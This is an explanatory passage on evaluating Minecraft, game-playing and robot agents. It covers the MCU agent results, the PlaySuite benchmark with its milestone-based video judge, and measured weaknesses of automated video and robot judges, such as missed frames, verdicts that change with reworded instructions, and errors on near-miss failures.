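Zheng and colleagues tested four agents on 30 atomic tasks and five combined ones. STEVE-1 received text instructions, and GROOT received videos of people doing the tasks. The other two were versions of VPT, which takes no instructions. One learned by imitation alone, and the other also used reinforcement learning to learn to obtain diamonds. The averages below come from the paper's task-progress scores for individual tasks, because some of its printed averages don't match those scores.

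| Agent | Navigation | Tool use | Crafting | Mining | Combat | Building | All 30 atomic tasks | Combined tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GROOT | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| STEVE-1 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| VPT, imitation | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| VPT, diamonds | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

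The VPT agents serve as no-language baselines. The imitation version had the highest navigation score, so the navigation tasks give almost no evidence that STEVE-1 or GROOT followed instructions. Mining gives better evidence, since GROOT scored twice as high as either VPT agent. Over all 30 tasks, STEVE-1 scored only 0.06 higher than an agent given no instructions.

Three of the four agents did worse on combined tasks. The exception was the diamond-seeking VPT, which scored 0.90 on making a crafting table from scratch, an early step towards finding diamonds, and zero on both farming tasks. Two of the combined tasks repeat atomic ones without the starting tools, and only GROOT scored lower on either of them than on the original. The drop therefore comes mainly from the other three combined tasks, which have different and possibly harder goals.

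A cleaner test kept each task's goal the same and changed the surroundings. Across six tasks, GROOT's average progress fell from 0.50 in the simple version to 0.36 in the hard one. On "sleep in bed", it fell from 0.85 to 0.50. The simple version of that task put the bed in front of the agent on an empty plain. The hard version put both inside a house, where GROOT sometimes opened a chest or walked out. With ten attempts per version, the figures for single tasks are rough, but opening a chest suggests that GROOT had learned to use whatever object was in front of it.

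### PlaySuite: milestones in place of a reward

In PlaySuite, an agent gets one general instruction, which is to make as much progress as it can in each of 5,734 games. Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues took 5,630 of the games from itch.io, a site where independent developers publish games, and 104 from PyWeek, a contest for games written in Python (*A Large-Scale Benchmark for Interactive Visual Intelligence*, 2026). The agent receives the screen and any instructions the developer wrote, and replies with key presses or clicks. The game pauses while the agent decides, and a run lasts about five minutes of game time.

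The games have no common score, so the researchers defined milestones that could appear in almost any of them. The judge, Qwen3.5-9B, receives one frame per second and a description of the game. The prompt instructs it to report whether certain events are visible at least once, with a time for each, and to answer "false" when uncertain. It is also told not to rate skill or overall progress. A fixed rule then uses the answers to assign the run the highest level it qualifies for.

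| Level | What the video must show |
|---|---|
| 4, Completed | A victory screen, or credits after finishing the game |
| 3, Substantial | A completed objective, or both a new area and a rising score |
| 2, Partial | A new area or a rising score |
| 1, Minimal | Clear control by the player, with at least two different interactions |
| 0, None | None of the above |

For example, an agent that collects one coin and runs into the next room reaches level 3, the same as one that clears a whole stage. Researchers who think this is too generous can change the rule and rescore every run without using the judge again, whereas MCU's holistic ratings would require new verdicts.

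A rising score doesn't always mean that the agent achieved something. The milestone includes money and other resources, which some management games add automatically as time passes. This may partly explain why 27% of runs in simulation games and 25% in strategy games reached at least Partial, compared with about 10% in puzzle and adventure games. In a puzzle game, a player can work out half the solution without changing any counter. Testing an agent that presses random keys would show how much progress is possible without skill, but the researchers report no such baseline.

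### Checking the PlaySuite judge

Fourteen models played the games with and without a record of their recent actions, for a total of roughly 160,000 runs. Watching them all would take more than 13,000 hours. The judge can process about 277 full-length itch.io videos per hour on one graphics processor.

Six people checked a sample of 60 videos without knowing which model was playing. The judge's level was within one of a person's in 90.4% of comparisons, and two people were within one level of each other in 93.0%. Agreement within one level is a very loose measure of accuracy, however. On itch.io, the judge rated at least 80% of the runs without a record of recent actions None or Minimal. If the true levels were similar, a judge that rated every run Minimal would be within one level on all of those runs and on every Partial run.

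Counting ratings within one level as agreement also misses errors at the boundary between Minimal and Partial, which matters most for the benchmark's headline percentages. A judge that rated every Minimal run as Partial would still have perfect agreement by this measure, but the share of runs reaching Partial could rise from 20% to nearly 100%.

Krippendorff's alpha is a stricter measure because it corrects for agreement expected by chance and gives larger differences more weight. It was 0.624 among the six people and 0.605 with the judge as a seventh rater. The drop is small partly because the judge is only one of seven raters. If the overall spread of ratings stayed the same, agreement between the judge and individual people would be about 0.56. The judge is still reasonably close to the human raters, who often disagreed with each other.

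Another judge, Gemma-4-31B, agreed with people on 82.5% of milestones, almost as often as Qwen3.5-9B (84.4%). But its levels were within one of people's levels only 77.3% of the time. Under PlaySuite's rule, a single mistaken milestone can change the level a lot, since wrongly reporting a victory screen raises a run straight to level 4.

The researchers also built a tool that overlays the agent's replies and actions on the video, along with the judge's timestamped claims. If the judge claims the score rose at 2:14, a reviewer can jump there and check. This is much faster than watching the whole run, but it works better for false passes than for false fails, because the judge records no timestamp for an event it misses.

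Four of the players are Qwen models, like the judge. Language models that grade text can favour their own outputs, but this judge sees gameplay rather than the player's writing, so favouritism is probably less likely. The researchers could test for it by checking whether the judge's scores exceed human ratings by more for Qwen players than for other players.

### Little progress in most games

Without a record of recent actions, the best player, Qwen3-Omni, averaged 0.84 on itch.io and 1.26 on PyWeek, reaching Partial or better in 19.5% and 37.0% of runs. When the prompt included the last three interactions, Gemma-4-26B scored highest, averaging 1.02 on itch.io and 1.37 on PyWeek. Most of the other players did worse with that record than without it. The players often misread the screen, clicked in the wrong place or repeated an action that had no effect. All were fairly small open-weight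 models, so these results don't show what the strongest current systems can do.

A larger benchmark mainly helps separate players with similar scores. Rankings from random samples of 200 itch.io games had a median rank correlation of 0.937 with the full ranking, but identified the top model only 55.5% of the time. With 2,000 games, the top model was identified 87.5% of the time.

### Near misses, missed frames and changed wording

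Navasardyan and colleagues measured these judges' mistakes in more detail, using 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. Gemini 3 Flash, the best judge on average, had a balanced accuracy of 90% on one set of household-style tasks but only 60% on assembling small parts, where no other model did better. When a robot has to fit a peg into a hole, success and failure may differ by only a few dozen pixels.

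A judge can overlook evidence it has been given. In one example, grapes appeared to be between a gripper's jaws in one camera view, but two other views showed them still on the table. The judge had all three views and passed the attempt. Cropping the video to the relevant area raised Gemini's average slightly, from 77.3% to 79.7%.

A judge can do much better on a robot it was trained on. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a judge on more than 50,000 records and reports 95.2% balanced accuracy on 268 new episodes from one robot model. But Navasardyan and colleagues found that specialised judges had lower average accuracy across the sources than the models they were trained from, in all five cases they could compare.

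The labels can be wrong too. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failed robot episodes, about a quarter of which involved a success condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it. A judge that passed one of these episodes might be right to disagree with the label.

Sampling frames can also cause a judge to miss brief events. A message that stays on screen for half a second has a 50% chance of appearing in the frames given to PlaySuite's judge, and a 33% chance for MCU's. *PlaylistEval* (2026), which tests systems on very long videos, examined 100 wrong verdicts. In about 15% of them, the system had found the right half-minute but sampled no frame of the deciding moment. But sampling more frames may not raise average accuracy much. In *PhyGround* (2026), which tests judges on computer-generated videos, increasing the rate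 from one to eight frames per second made little difference, including for the base version of Qwen3.5-9B. The paper still warns that judges may miss very fast events.

Verdicts can also change when the video stays the same and only the wording of the instruction changes. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave judges 2,390 robot trajectories with an average of nine wordings of each instruction. One instruction, "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl", became "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". Three language models had checked that the meaning stayed the same. The judges scored progress from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 1 or 2 as failure and 4 or 5 as success. The table shows how often a judge gave both verdicts to the same trajectory.

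| Judge | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Action reworded as a goal, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 14% | 16% |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 3% | 7% | 9% |

One contradiction among all the wordings is enough to count, so a single rewording is less likely to change the verdict than these figures suggest. For GPT-5.1, about 10% of the rewordings in the last column changed it. RoboReward's small numbers may also make it look better than it is, because the trajectories came from its own project's benchmark.

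In MCU, GPT-4o writes new criteria for each task, which adds another source of variation in wording. PlaySuite uses the same milestone questions every time. A benchmark of free-form instructions could give the judge each request in several wordings and average the scores. In Jeung and colleagues' tests, this reduced the contradictions but didn't eliminate them.

### How average agreement hides the hardest cases

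Two judges with the same average error can differ greatly in usefulness. In Jeung and colleagues' last group of rewordings, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed the human progress score by an average of 0.97 points. But when each had to choose the best of 20 attempts, Flash-Lite's choices had an average true score of 3.22, barely above the 3.16 expected from random choice, while Sonnet's averaged 3.98.

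Average accuracy can also look good when most test cases have the same correct answer. RoboFAC-7B, a specialised judge, had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. Navasardyan and colleagues found that, on a balanced set, the judge rejected all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes, for a balanced accuracy of 53%.

Balanced accuracy can also mislead because it treats all failures alike, so a test made up mostly of obvious failures can make a judge look better than it is. *Guardian* (2025) describes a judge that recognised about 91% of successes and 96% of failures in which the robot made no progress. The judge apparently caught only 61% of failures in which the robot handled the right object but left it in the wrong state or place.

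The errors then become more common as agents improve. Suppose an agent succeeds 40% of the time and makes no progress when it fails. With Guardian's error rates, its observed success rate is 0.91 × 40% + 0.04 × 60%, or about 39%. After more training, it still succeeds 40% of the time, but all its failures are near misses, with the cup beside the shelf instead of on it. The observed rate becomes 0.91 × 40% + 0.39 × 60%, or about 60%. The agent now gets closer to succeeding, but the 21-point rise in its observed success rate comes entirely from judging errors.

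Researchers can detect this by reporting the judge's errors separately for obvious failures and near misses, and repeating the human check whenever agents improve. PlaySuite's 60 checked videos came from models that usually made little progress, so they probably include few of the nearly finished games that stronger agents will produce.
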